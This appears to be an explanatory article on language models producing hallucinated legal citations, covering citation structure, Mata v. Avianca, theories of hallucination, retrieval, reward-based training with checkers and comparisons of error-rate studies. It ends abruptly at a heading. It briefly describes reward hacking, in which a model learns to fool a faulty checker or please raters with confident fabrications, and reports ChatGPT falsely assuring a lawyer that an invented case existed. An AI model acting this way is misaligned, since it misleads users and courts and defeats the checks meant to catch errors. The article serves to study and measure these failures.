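# Detecting hallucinated legal citations in language models, and how far fact checks based on reinforcement learning can be relied on

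## Legal citations, language models and training by reward

A legal citation is a short coded reference to the court decision, statute or rule that supports a statement of law. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent citations, but some are wrong. A citation is hallucinated if a model wrote it and got at least one thing wrong about the source, whether its existence, name, page, quotation or content. If the cited case does not exist, the citation is fabricated. Lawyers and people who represent themselves have put hallucinated citations, including fabricated ones, into court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, had collected 1,600 examples of such filings from 35 countries by the time of an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

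Software can check a model's finished text for these errors. Developers can also use the results to train the model to write fewer false citations. They do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score. The quality of the check matters more when it is used in training, because the model can learn to pass a faulty check without citing more accurately.

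### The parts of a citation

A library guide from Salisbury University labels the parts of the citation *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994). The names are the parties. "F.3d" is the reporter, a published series of decisions, here the third series of the Federal Reporter. The decision begins on page 913 of volume 60. The volume, reporter and first page make up the reporter citation, which readers use to find the decision. The law library of Loyola University Chicago tells students to go to the volume and then to the page. The next number, 915, is the pincite, the exact page that is supposed to support the writer's statement. The parenthesis gives the court (the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit) and the year.

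The parts of a legal citation must agree with one another, and a mismatch alone can make the citation wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The decision at 995 F.2d 348 is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone who looked up only the number would find a real case and might check no further.

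One decision can also have many citations. Martin (2012), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, shows the LexisNexis database's heading for a 1989 Supreme Court copyright case, which lists eight parallel citations. A lawyer normally gives only one of them, 490 U.S. 730. Many other decisions are never printed in a reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number such as "2019 WL 1396975". WL stands for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' subscription service, and the digits after it are a serial number that doesn't identify the parties or the court. In one filing that Liu and colleagues describe, an attorney gave this number for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, supposedly a Pennsylvania ruling, but on Westlaw it belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York.

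Such numbers often don't work in other databases. The research service Casetext advised its users to search for unreported cases by name, because it did not list them under their Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Pincites, which point to a specific page, are even harder to convert. When a judge cites a page of Westlaw's own pagination, Lexis cannot supply the equivalent, according to *Where U.S. Judges Find the Law*. A person or program without the right subscription may therefore be unable to confirm a valid citation.

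Legal arguments depend on citations. In a common law system, judges make much of the law through opinions that build on earlier ones, so a claim about what the law is needs a decision or statute behind it. Lawyers in US federal courts also have a formal duty to support their claims. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever presents a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

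### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known breach of that duty involving a chatbot came in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that struck his knee, and Avianca answered that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, whose firm had limited access to federal cases, asked ChatGPT for decisions that would extend the deadline. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief without reading any of the cases it cited and filed it on 1 March. ChatGPT had made up six of the decisions. In June, Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

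The best known of the six, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", is correctly formatted. Castel traced the reporter citation to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court that begins on page 1291 of the same volume. When he ordered copies of the opinions, the lawyers produced excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The "Varghese" excerpt cited further cases, some of which did not exist, while others were real, with correct names and numbers, but did not discuss the point they were cited for.

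Schwartz had searched for "Varghese" and found nothing. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to access. Castel rejected this excuse and found bad faith, although an empty search result can mean either that a case is fake or that the database is incomplete. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. It answered that "Varghese" does "indeed exist" and that Westlaw and LexisNexis carried it. Castel saw nothing improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after their opponent and the court had questioned them.

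### Why a model writes a citation to nothing

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large body of text which strings are probable. It easily learns the format of legal citations. Charlotin told AFP that this format never varies, "so it's easy for an AI to follow a template and generate fake ones". But the volume and page numbers that go with a case name are arbitrary, so the model can't infer them from the template and can only know them if it has memorised them.

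Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this difference between pattern and arbitrary fact into a theorem. They split all plausible strings into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$, and set up a test: given a mixture of half valid text and half random errors, sort the one from the other. Any language model can take this test if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The model's rate of errors when it writes then has a floor:

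$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{test}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of strings that the model sorts wrongly, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. Spelling follows rules, so models sort it well and seldom misspell. Birthdays follow no rule, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction $|V|/|E|$ is tiny and the floor stays high. Reporter citations should behave like birthdays, with an even smaller fraction. The third series of the Federal Reporter alone runs past volume 900, and a volume like the one in *Mata* has more than a thousand pages, so each case name has one correct citation and many hundreds of thousands of wrong ones.

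After pretraining, a model's hallucination rate on facts such as birthdays should be at least the fraction of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Landmark cases recur throughout legal writing, whereas a routine trial court ruling may appear once or never. By this reasoning, hallucinations should be concentrated among obscure cases, though Kalai and colleagues did not test legal citations.

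False answers are still avoidable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and the second stage of training (post-training) could in principle teach a model to give that reply when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise a model's score. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

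Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. It contrasts this with a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. The two results are compatible, because a model that cannot avoid every error may still provide a usable signal of when it is likely to make one.

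### What retrieval changes

The usual remedy is to hand the model documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. Their system had a retriever, which searched 21 million short passages of Wikipedia for those closest to the question, and a generator, which wrote an answer with those passages in front of it. In one of their two versions the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

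$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The retriever supplies the first factor, and the generator supplies the second. Human judges compared 452 pairs of outputs, one from the retrieval system and one from the same kind of generator without retrieval. They found the retrieval system's output more factual in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare legal retrieval to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval must answer from what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system first looks the case up in a legal database, and the model reads the year from the record.

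Both the retriever and the generator can still go wrong. Retrievers mostly match text, but legal relevance also depends on the court, the date and whether a later case has overruled the decision. Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, answered one of Magesh and colleagues' test questions with the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so checking that it existed would not have caught the error. The generator can also depart from the retrieved text. Lewis and colleagues counted it as a strength that their system got 11.8% of questions right when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In law this is a hazard, because the model can produce a citation from memory that the reader assumes came from the database. Magesh and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in the retrieval tools than in GPT-4, but still a substantial number.

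GPT-4 was the natural comparison in 2024, and much of the early evidence concerns GPT-4-class models: GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and others of roughly that capability. The most capable models are now several generations newer. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT's default models up to GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and ran one of their checking agents on Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have released stronger models since. A result for a GPT-4-class model is therefore no guide to a current one unless someone has repeated the measurement.

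### Policy, reward and checker

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. It receives a prompt $c$ and writes a response $r$. A scoring procedure assigns the response a number, the reward $R(r \mid c)$, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with a high reward become more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Algorithms differ in the details (GRPO, for instance, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt), but they all train the policy to increase its reward, so training favours true responses only to the extent that the reward does.

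Chatbot developers commonly derive the reward from human preferences, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible fabrication can then receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. This is reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

The reward can instead come from a checker, or verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether a citation, or the claim attached to it, is correct. A checker may only look up a number in a database, or it may be a second language model that reads the cited decision.

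The verdict still has to be converted into a numerical reward, and the values chosen affect when guessing is worthwhile. Suppose a correct citation earns 1 point, leaving the citation out earns 0, and a false one loses $k$ points. If a policy is right with probability $p$, citing raises its average reward only if $p - k(1-p) > 0$, that is, if $p > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, any guess that has a chance of being right is worthwhile, but with a penalty of 3, the chance must be above 75%. This calculation assumes that the checker is always right.

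"A fact check based on reinforcement learning" can mean two things. It can mean using a checker's verdicts to train the model that writes. For example, a developer might look up every citation in a draft brief and reward the model for those that exist, which leaves the checker unchanged. It can also mean using reinforcement learning to train the checker itself. The checker is then the policy. It reads a claim and a court decision, returns a verdict, and receives a reward when the verdict matches a reference, such as a human expert's label.

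When a check serves as the reward, training pushes the writing model towards false citations that the checker accepts. A checker that was trained by reinforcement learning but only screens finished briefs isn't exposed to this pressure, and its reliability depends more on the labels and examples in its training. A developer who trains a checker by reward and then uses its verdicts to train a writing model would have both problems.

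### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can fail in two directions. A miss is a hallucinated citation that it lets through, and a false alarm is a correct citation that it flags. Suppose a checker reads 100 citations, of which 10 are hallucinated (the counts are invented for illustration):

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated citation | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
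| Correct citation | 8 (false alarms) | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated citations that the checker catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 8 of 16, or 50%. The F1 score combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives about 62%. Accuracy would be misleading here, because the checker scores 90%, but so would a program that passed every citation unread and had a recall of zero.

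Precision also depends on how common the errors are. If the same checker is given 1,000 citations, including the same 10 hallucinated ones, it still catches 8. But at the same rate of false alarms it now flags 88 correct citations, and its precision drops to about 8%. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of the excerpts from briefs in their test set, and say that this does not reflect the rate in real documents. Precision measured on such a set will not carry over to an ordinary brief.

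F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a lawyer would care more about recall, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check in the reporter, while a miss may put a false citation before a judge. The errors have different effects in training, where each miss rewards the writing model for a false citation and each false alarm penalises it for a correct one. If the false alarms fall mostly on obscure decisions missing from the checker's database, the model will learn to avoid those decisions, even where one of them is the best authority for the client.

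## What counts as a hallucinated citation

The number of misses and false alarms depends on how researchers define a hallucinated citation. Their definitions differ, so a citation to a real case can count as an error in one study and as correct in another.

### Five kinds of error in court filings

Liu and colleagues built their taxonomy from errors in real US filings. They also planted errors from each category in their test set, and these sometimes make a category's scope clearer than the court examples do.

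A non-existent citation matches no real case. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal lawsuit in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist.

A case-name mismatch pairs the name of one case with the reporter citation or database number of another. For example, a filing in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (2025) cited *Tinch* with another case's Westlaw number.

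An incorrect pincite gives the right case but a page that does not support the quotation or statement. The court example, *SASC, LLC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), fits only loosely because the attorney had given no page at all, and the Ohio federal court warned that it would disregard citations without one. For the test set, Liu and colleagues always moved the page to an earlier one in the same opinion, such as from "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". Courts often repeat a point within an opinion, so some of the altered pages may still support the statement.

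A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that the cited case does not contain. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025) quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct", but the decision has no such passage. Liu and colleagues planted milder misquotes by replacing a word or two with synonyms, which made the quotation false without changing the statement of law. In one, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions".

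Content misrepresentation means citing a real case for something that is not in it. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), the defendant's attorney wrote that a Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had stressed that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real 2007 decision, but it contains no ruling on how a complaint must identify the defamatory words. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of error the most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

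A citation can have several of these faults, such as a wrong name and a false quotation, though Liu and colleagues planted only one fault in each citation.

Each kind of error also requires different evidence to detect. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the same research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain that a database look-up can identify non-existent citations and mismatched names. Checking pincites, quotations and content requires the opinion itself. Even the opinion's text may not be enough to check a pincite, because the checker has to know where each printed page begins. Commercial publishers created much of that pagination, and free databases often lack it. Checking a quotation only requires comparing strings, with some allowance for brackets and spacing. To detect misrepresented content, a person or program has to understand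 both the brief and the decision.

### Whether an answer is true and whether its source supports it

The Princeton scheme starts from a citation on the page, whereas earlier work examined errors in a model's answers to questions. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hallucinations by what the answer conflicts with. An answer can conflict with the prompt, as when a model misdescribes an opinion that the user supplied. It can depart from the model's training data. It can also conflict with the facts of the world, which here means misstating the law.

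Dahl and colleagues measured only conflicts with the facts. They argued that a lawyer might welcome some departures from the prompt or the training data, such as a summary that drops needless detail or a new analogy, but could never accept a misstatement of binding law. The standards can also conflict with each other. If a user's question contains a false premise, an answer faithful to the question will be factually wrong.

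Dahl and colleagues asked fourteen types of question, ranging from which court decided a case to what its central holding is (the ruling on the law that decides the case). Some of these sound like the Princeton kinds but measure something else. The "existence" question asks whether a named case is real, and every case in the main experiment was real, so a model could hallucinate on this question only by denying a real case. Citing a non-existent case in a brief is the opposite mistake. For quotations, they accepted an approximate match with the opinion's text, so a synonym that Liu and colleagues would count as a misquote could pass. They also did not count a refusal to answer as a hallucination.

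Magesh and colleagues judge tools that answer with citations on both correctness and groundedness, because they found a single verdict of true or false inadequate. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant. They assess groundedness only for correct answers. Such an answer is grounded if valid references to relevant legal documents support its key statements, misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. They call a response hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A correct but ungrounded answer counts only as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

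Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded. The same answer citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case behind the police warning to suspects, is correct but misgrounded. A fact check that looked only at the statement of law would miss this error, and so would a check that the cited case exists, since *Miranda* is real.

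Computer scientists call an answer "grounded" if it follows the documents that the system retrieved, whether or not those documents are the right ones. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires support from the law that actually governs the question. The abortion answer from Lexis+ AI meets only the weaker definition. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned, but got the law wrong because it relied on that decision's description of the overruled *Casey*.

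Companies that sell legal research tools have used narrower definitions. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve "hallucination" for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another described hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues accept this claim only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real decision by a different judge.

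The three research definitions, read literally, also disagree about some errors:

| Error | Liu and colleagues' five kinds | Dahl and colleagues | Magesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right case, wrong page | Counted | Not tested | Not addressed |
| Synonym inside a quotation | Counted | Can pass as an approximate match | Not addressed |
| True statement of law, citation to an unrelated case | Counted | Counted if the answer misstates what the case held | Counted as misgrounded |
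| False statement of law, no citation | Not counted | Counted | Counted as incorrect |
| Accurate account of an overruled case, offered as current law | Not counted | Counted | Counted |

Liu and colleagues' scheme is the strictest about the citation itself, but it does not cover false sentences that cite no authority. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's AI tool produce such sentences. In one answer, it stated an exception to a rule about courts of equity without a citation, so a citation checker would have had nothing to check. The wording matched a Missouri decision in the search results below the answer, but the state's supreme court had overruled that decision on this point. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and then withheld citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law.

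### Hard cases

"In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" is certainly wrong, but it is less clear whether to count it as a non-existent citation or a mismatch. The Second Circuit's *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* (1993) begins on page 346 of the same volume, so page 348 is inside that decision. New York courts cite *Malcolm* from page 346 for its criteria on when to combine asbestos lawsuits, a subject far from grand juries. A look-up that matches only first pages would report a non-existent citation. One that accepts any page of a decision would return *Malcolm* and report a mismatch, which is how Liu and colleagues describe the error. Both look-ups flag the citation, so the choice between them changes the breakdown of errors by kind but not the overall error rate.

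The "Varghese" citation from *Mata* raises the same problem, because its page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar* but no real case has its name. In their paper, Liu and colleagues define a mismatch as a name and a number from two different real cases, which would make "Varghese" non-existent. In their blog post, the number only has to lead to a real case other than the named one, which would make "Varghese" a mismatch. The non-existent citations in the test set avoid this problem because the researchers gave them made-up reporters, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". That probably also makes them easier to catch than "Varghese", which cites a real volume of a real reporter.

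If the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the citation, it may also cover human typing errors. A brief in *Abbey v. United States*, written before lawyers had chatbots, cites *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659, but the decision is at 276 F.3d 659. Liu and colleagues had assumed that their source briefs, all filed between 2012 and 2021, were free of such mistakes. When a checking agent kept flagging passages the researchers had not altered, they looked again and corrected 17 small errors in the originals. One brief quoted a court's words as "so theoretical and broad" when the opinion has "so abstract and sweeping", an error that looks just like the synonym swaps the researchers had planted.

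These are not hallucinations in the usual sense, because no language model wrote them. But a checker cannot determine who typed a citation, and a judge who looks up *Vela* will be sent to the wrong page either way. Liu and colleagues relabelled the clear typing errors as errors, so that a checker gets credit for finding them. They made the label optional for doubtful items, such as "factchecking" written for "fact checking", or a case that they could not locate but would not call fake. Flagging an optional item counts as a correct detection, but a checker is not penalized for ignoring it. Authorship still matters for measuring how often models hallucinate, because a count of all the errors in a modern brief includes some that people made.

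The definitions differ more sharply over overruled cases. Suppose a brief cites *Casey* for the abortion standard that *Casey* set. The case exists, and its name, page, quotation and content can all be right, so none of the five Princeton kinds applies, but the brief misstates current law. Magesh and colleagues coded citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, though they conceded that groundedness may lie on a spectrum and that such a case can still help a lawyer begin research.

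How the writer uses the case matters too. Lexis+ AI described the rule of a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it. That is content misrepresentation even under the Princeton scheme, because *Lopez* contradicts the answer's claim. If the tool had cited *Arturo D.* itself, the error would have fallen outside the scheme. A checker also cannot reject every case that carries a warning, because Westlaw's red flag, for example, means that a decision is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the brief relies on.

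Identifying content misrepresentation also requires readers to agree on what a case holds. A sentence can appear in an opinion without being the court's ruling. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*. The words were in the opinion, but the court was only describing a company announcement. Judges also make remarks that aren't needed to decide the case, known as dicta, which don't bind later courts. A checker that searches for matching text would accept both as support.

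Experts mostly agree on such questions, though not always. A second, senior expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentation labels in Liu and colleagues' test set and agreed with 95% of them. The rest were borderline. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth reader grade 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated without seeing the first grades, and the two sets matched in 85.4% of cases. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

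$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Magesh and colleagues' value was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their lower raw agreement does not mean that their graders were worse, because many of the Princeton labels describe changes that the researchers made deliberately, whereas the errors in the research tools' answers were unplanned. But since careful readers graded about one answer in seven differently, a checker's disagreements with a single reader's labels cannot all be mistakes.

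### From definition to error rate and checker

The choice of definition can greatly change the reported error rate for the same model output. Liu and colleagues describe five kinds of hallucinated citation, but they did not use all five when they measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if no real case matched it or if the case name and reporter citation disagreed, and they call the result a conservative lower bound. Their figures therefore count it as a success when a model cites a real case for a rule that does not appear in it.

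The measured hallucination rate also depends on how a definition is applied. For complex questions, such as what a case held, Dahl and colleagues had no answer key. They asked a model the same question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This also gives only a lower bound, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Liu and colleagues later took 300 of these answers, one for each case, and checked them by hand against Westlaw. The contradiction test had marked 185 of them (62%) as hallucinated, but the hand check found only 42 correct, which raises the rate to 86%. Neither percentage is a general error rate, because the researchers chose the sample to favour answers that had passed the contradiction test.

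Studies also differ in whether they count citations or answers. Liu and colleagues report the share of citations that are hallucinated, while Magesh and colleagues report the share of answers that contain a hallucination. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of a model's citations are wrong, that errors are independent, and that each answer has six citations. Then $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, of answers would have at least one wrong citation.

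The definition also determines what sources a checker needs. If only fabricated cases and mismatched names count, a good database of names and reporter citations is enough. Detecting misquotes and wrong pincites requires the full text with its page breaks. The checker must interpret the opinion to judge whether a case supports a statement, and it needs a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated a case, to catch overruled authority. CourtListener, the free database that Liu and colleagues' agents searched, does not record whether a case is still good law. Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand, partly because the reason an answer was wrong often lay outside the document it cited, in a later case or a change in the law. A checker that reads only the cited opinion will miss those errors. One that only confirms that cases exist would pass the *Miranda* answer,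 and if used as a training reward, it would give the model the same reward for citing *Miranda* as for citing *Obergefell*.

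## How often models invent citations, and how that is measured

Published hallucination rates for GPT-4-class models run from about 1% to 58%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers took the measurement. Besides the definition of an error (the numerator) and the choice between citations, answers and documents (the denominator), a rate depends on the prompts and on the source of truth, meaning the records or readers that decide what is correct. The three main studies of US law differ on nearly all of these:

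| | Dahl and colleagues | Magesh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Best GPT-4o release |
| Counted as an error | Wrong answer, or two answers that contradict each other | Incorrect or misgrounded answer | No such case, or name and number do not match |
| Out of | Answers | Answers | Citations |
| Prompts | Questions about randomly chosen federal cases | Legal research questions | Requests to draft a court document |
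| Source of truth | Case records, or the model's own second answer | Human graders | CourtListener and Westlaw |
| Rate | 58% | 43% | 1.23% |

The last row does not establish a nearly fifty-fold improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The figures are nonetheless cited together, as in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models behave when legal authority is missing, which gives Magesh and colleagues' range for research tools, Dahl and colleagues' 58% and the Princeton trend within a few lines. The paper cites each correctly, but they are shares of different things.

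### Asking the same question twice

Dahl and colleagues asked four models about randomly selected federal court cases. For simple questions, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, they checked the answers against each case's database record. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions and Llama 2, the worst of the four, on 88%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who go to court without a lawyer, still quotes this range but acknowledges that models have improved a great deal since.

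A random sample of federal decisions is a hard test because most are obscure and the model can't choose which ones it is asked about. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on trial court cases, which fits Kalai and colleagues' reasoning about rare facts. A model drafting a brief can choose its own cases and will tend to pick ones that appeared often in its training data. The 58% therefore measures how well GPT-4 recalled arbitrary cases and is a poor guide to how many citations in a draft are false.

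Metadata doesn't show what a case held, so for such questions Dahl and colleagues looked for contradictions between a model's answers. If the model answers once that the court upheld a conviction and once that the court reversed it, at least one answer is false. This method detects the error without anyone having to know which answer is false.

A little algebra shows what this method can detect. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model gives with probability $c$, and several wrong ones, which it gives with probabilities $w_1, w_2, \dots$ Suppose also that any two different answers contradict each other. Two independent attempts then contradict each other with probability

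$$D = 1 - c^2 - \sum_i w_i^2$$

If the model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many possibilities, the last term is close to zero and $D$ is about 64%. The test then catches almost every pair that contains an error. If the other 40% of its answers are all the same wrong answer, $D$ drops to 48%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a $D$ of zero, although its error rate is 100%. The method measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

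The contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of pairs with at least one false answer, but it can exceed the share of single answers that are wrong. In the first example, 64% of pairs contain a contradiction, but only 40% of single answers are wrong, so the usual description of the method as a lower bound needs qualifying. For single answers, the guaranteed lower bound is half the contradiction rate, since a contradictory pair may have only one false answer. It can also be unclear whether two differently worded holdings conflict, and vague answers will seldom contradict anything.

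Models do repeat their mistakes. Of the 300 stated holdings that Liu and colleagues rechecked, 115 had passed the contradiction test. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so the test had missed at least 73 false holdings. The sample was not random, so these figures can't be used to estimate the labelling error rate for the full dataset of 1,494 entries.

### Grading research tools by hand

Magesh and colleagues avoided the blind spot by having people grade every answer. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust the test after seeing the results. They asked three commercial research tools and GPT-4 just over 200 questions. Some questions came from bar exams, some concerned a recent change in the law, and some rested on a false premise. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%,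 and GPT-4 on 43%.

These hallucination rates are percentages of all the questions, including those that a tool declined to answer or answered without support. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered another 65% accurately, so about one in five of its complete answers was a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI left more than 60% of the questions incomplete, and more than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations. A lawyer who relies only on complete answers would therefore encounter hallucinations about twice as often with Ask Practical Law AI. A company can also lower its tool's hallucination rate by having it decline more questions.

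These percentages measure how often answers failed. They are often mistaken for rates of fake citations, but an answer could fail even when every case in it was real. The researchers also chose questions to probe known weaknesses, so the rates don't describe ordinary law firm work. The comparison between tools is more reliable than any single figure, because all four systems answered the same questions and had the same graders.

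### Eight ChatGPT models and 92 drafting prompts

Most of the trouble in court has come from drafted documents, which Liu and colleagues measured directly. They collected filings known to contain AI hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against excusing a plaintiff from court fees. It lists her reasons and includes the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection."

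Liu and colleagues gave 92 such prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point: two versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The models wrote more than 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document if each prompt ran once, and the team looked them all up in CourtListener and Westlaw.

About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

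To test whether the rise is real, Liu and colleagues used bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times to see how much a result could vary by chance, and they report a p-value of 0.001. They compared GPT-5.1 with the best earlier release, which may exaggerate the gap, because the lowest of several noisy rates is usually low partly through luck. But the p-value stays below 3% even after a standard and strict correction, which multiplies it by 28, the number of possible pairs among the eight models. A more serious worry is that the documents may resemble one another. Both sample prompts in the paper's appendix concern the same plaintiff and the same kind of objection. If similar prompts lead a model into similar mistakes, the 92 prompts provide less information than 92 unrelated ones would.

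The cause of the rise is unclear. Obscure cases are harder to remember, but obscurity alone can't explain GPT-5.1's result. The newer models do cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmarks, with a median of more than 500 citations in other decisions. But the GPT-4o releases cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105, and one of them had the lowest error rate of all.

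The choice of prompts probably raises the rates, because every prompt comes from a filing that already contained errors. But the definition is narrow and doesn't count wrong pages, altered quotations or misdescribed holdings, which lowers the rates.

How many errors a definition misses by counting only non-existent citations depends on the model and the legal system, but a study of Colombian law gives some idea. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 15 models and 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions. Only 1.6% of the citations were to non-existent provisions, but another 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. Someone who checked only for existence would therefore report an error rate under 2%, while someone who also checked for support would report 47%. A language model classified the citations, and a three-person legal team verified a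 subset by hand. The team agreed with the model's flags in 91% of cases, including every case in which it had flagged a citation as wrong or invented.

### From one citation to a whole brief

Small rates per citation add up over a document, as in the earlier example of answers with six citations. If errors are independent and each citation is false with probability $p$, a brief with $n$ citations has at least one false citation with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a brief with 20 citations, the rates in the Princeton experiment give:

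| Model | Share of citations that are false | Expected false citations in the brief | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 5 | over 99% |

At GPT-4o's error rate of 1.23% per citation, a brief with 10 citations has a 12% chance of containing a false one, and a brief with 20 has a 22% chance. To keep the chance below 5% for 20 citations, a model would need an error rate of about 0.26% per citation, roughly a fifth of the best rate in the experiment. Liu and colleagues found that newer models write more citations per document, so the risk per document can grow even if the rate per citation stays the same.

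False citations are probably not independent of each other, as the table assumes. A model asked about an obscure point may invent several cases in a row, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. Clustering doesn't change the average number of false citations, but it concentrates them in fewer briefs. If they always came six at a time, the chance of finding any in a brief with 20 citations would fall from the table's 22% to 4% at GPT-4o's rate, and from 74% to 22% at GPT-5.1's. The table's percentages are therefore better read as illustrations of how small rates add up than as predictions.

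### When the answer key has gaps

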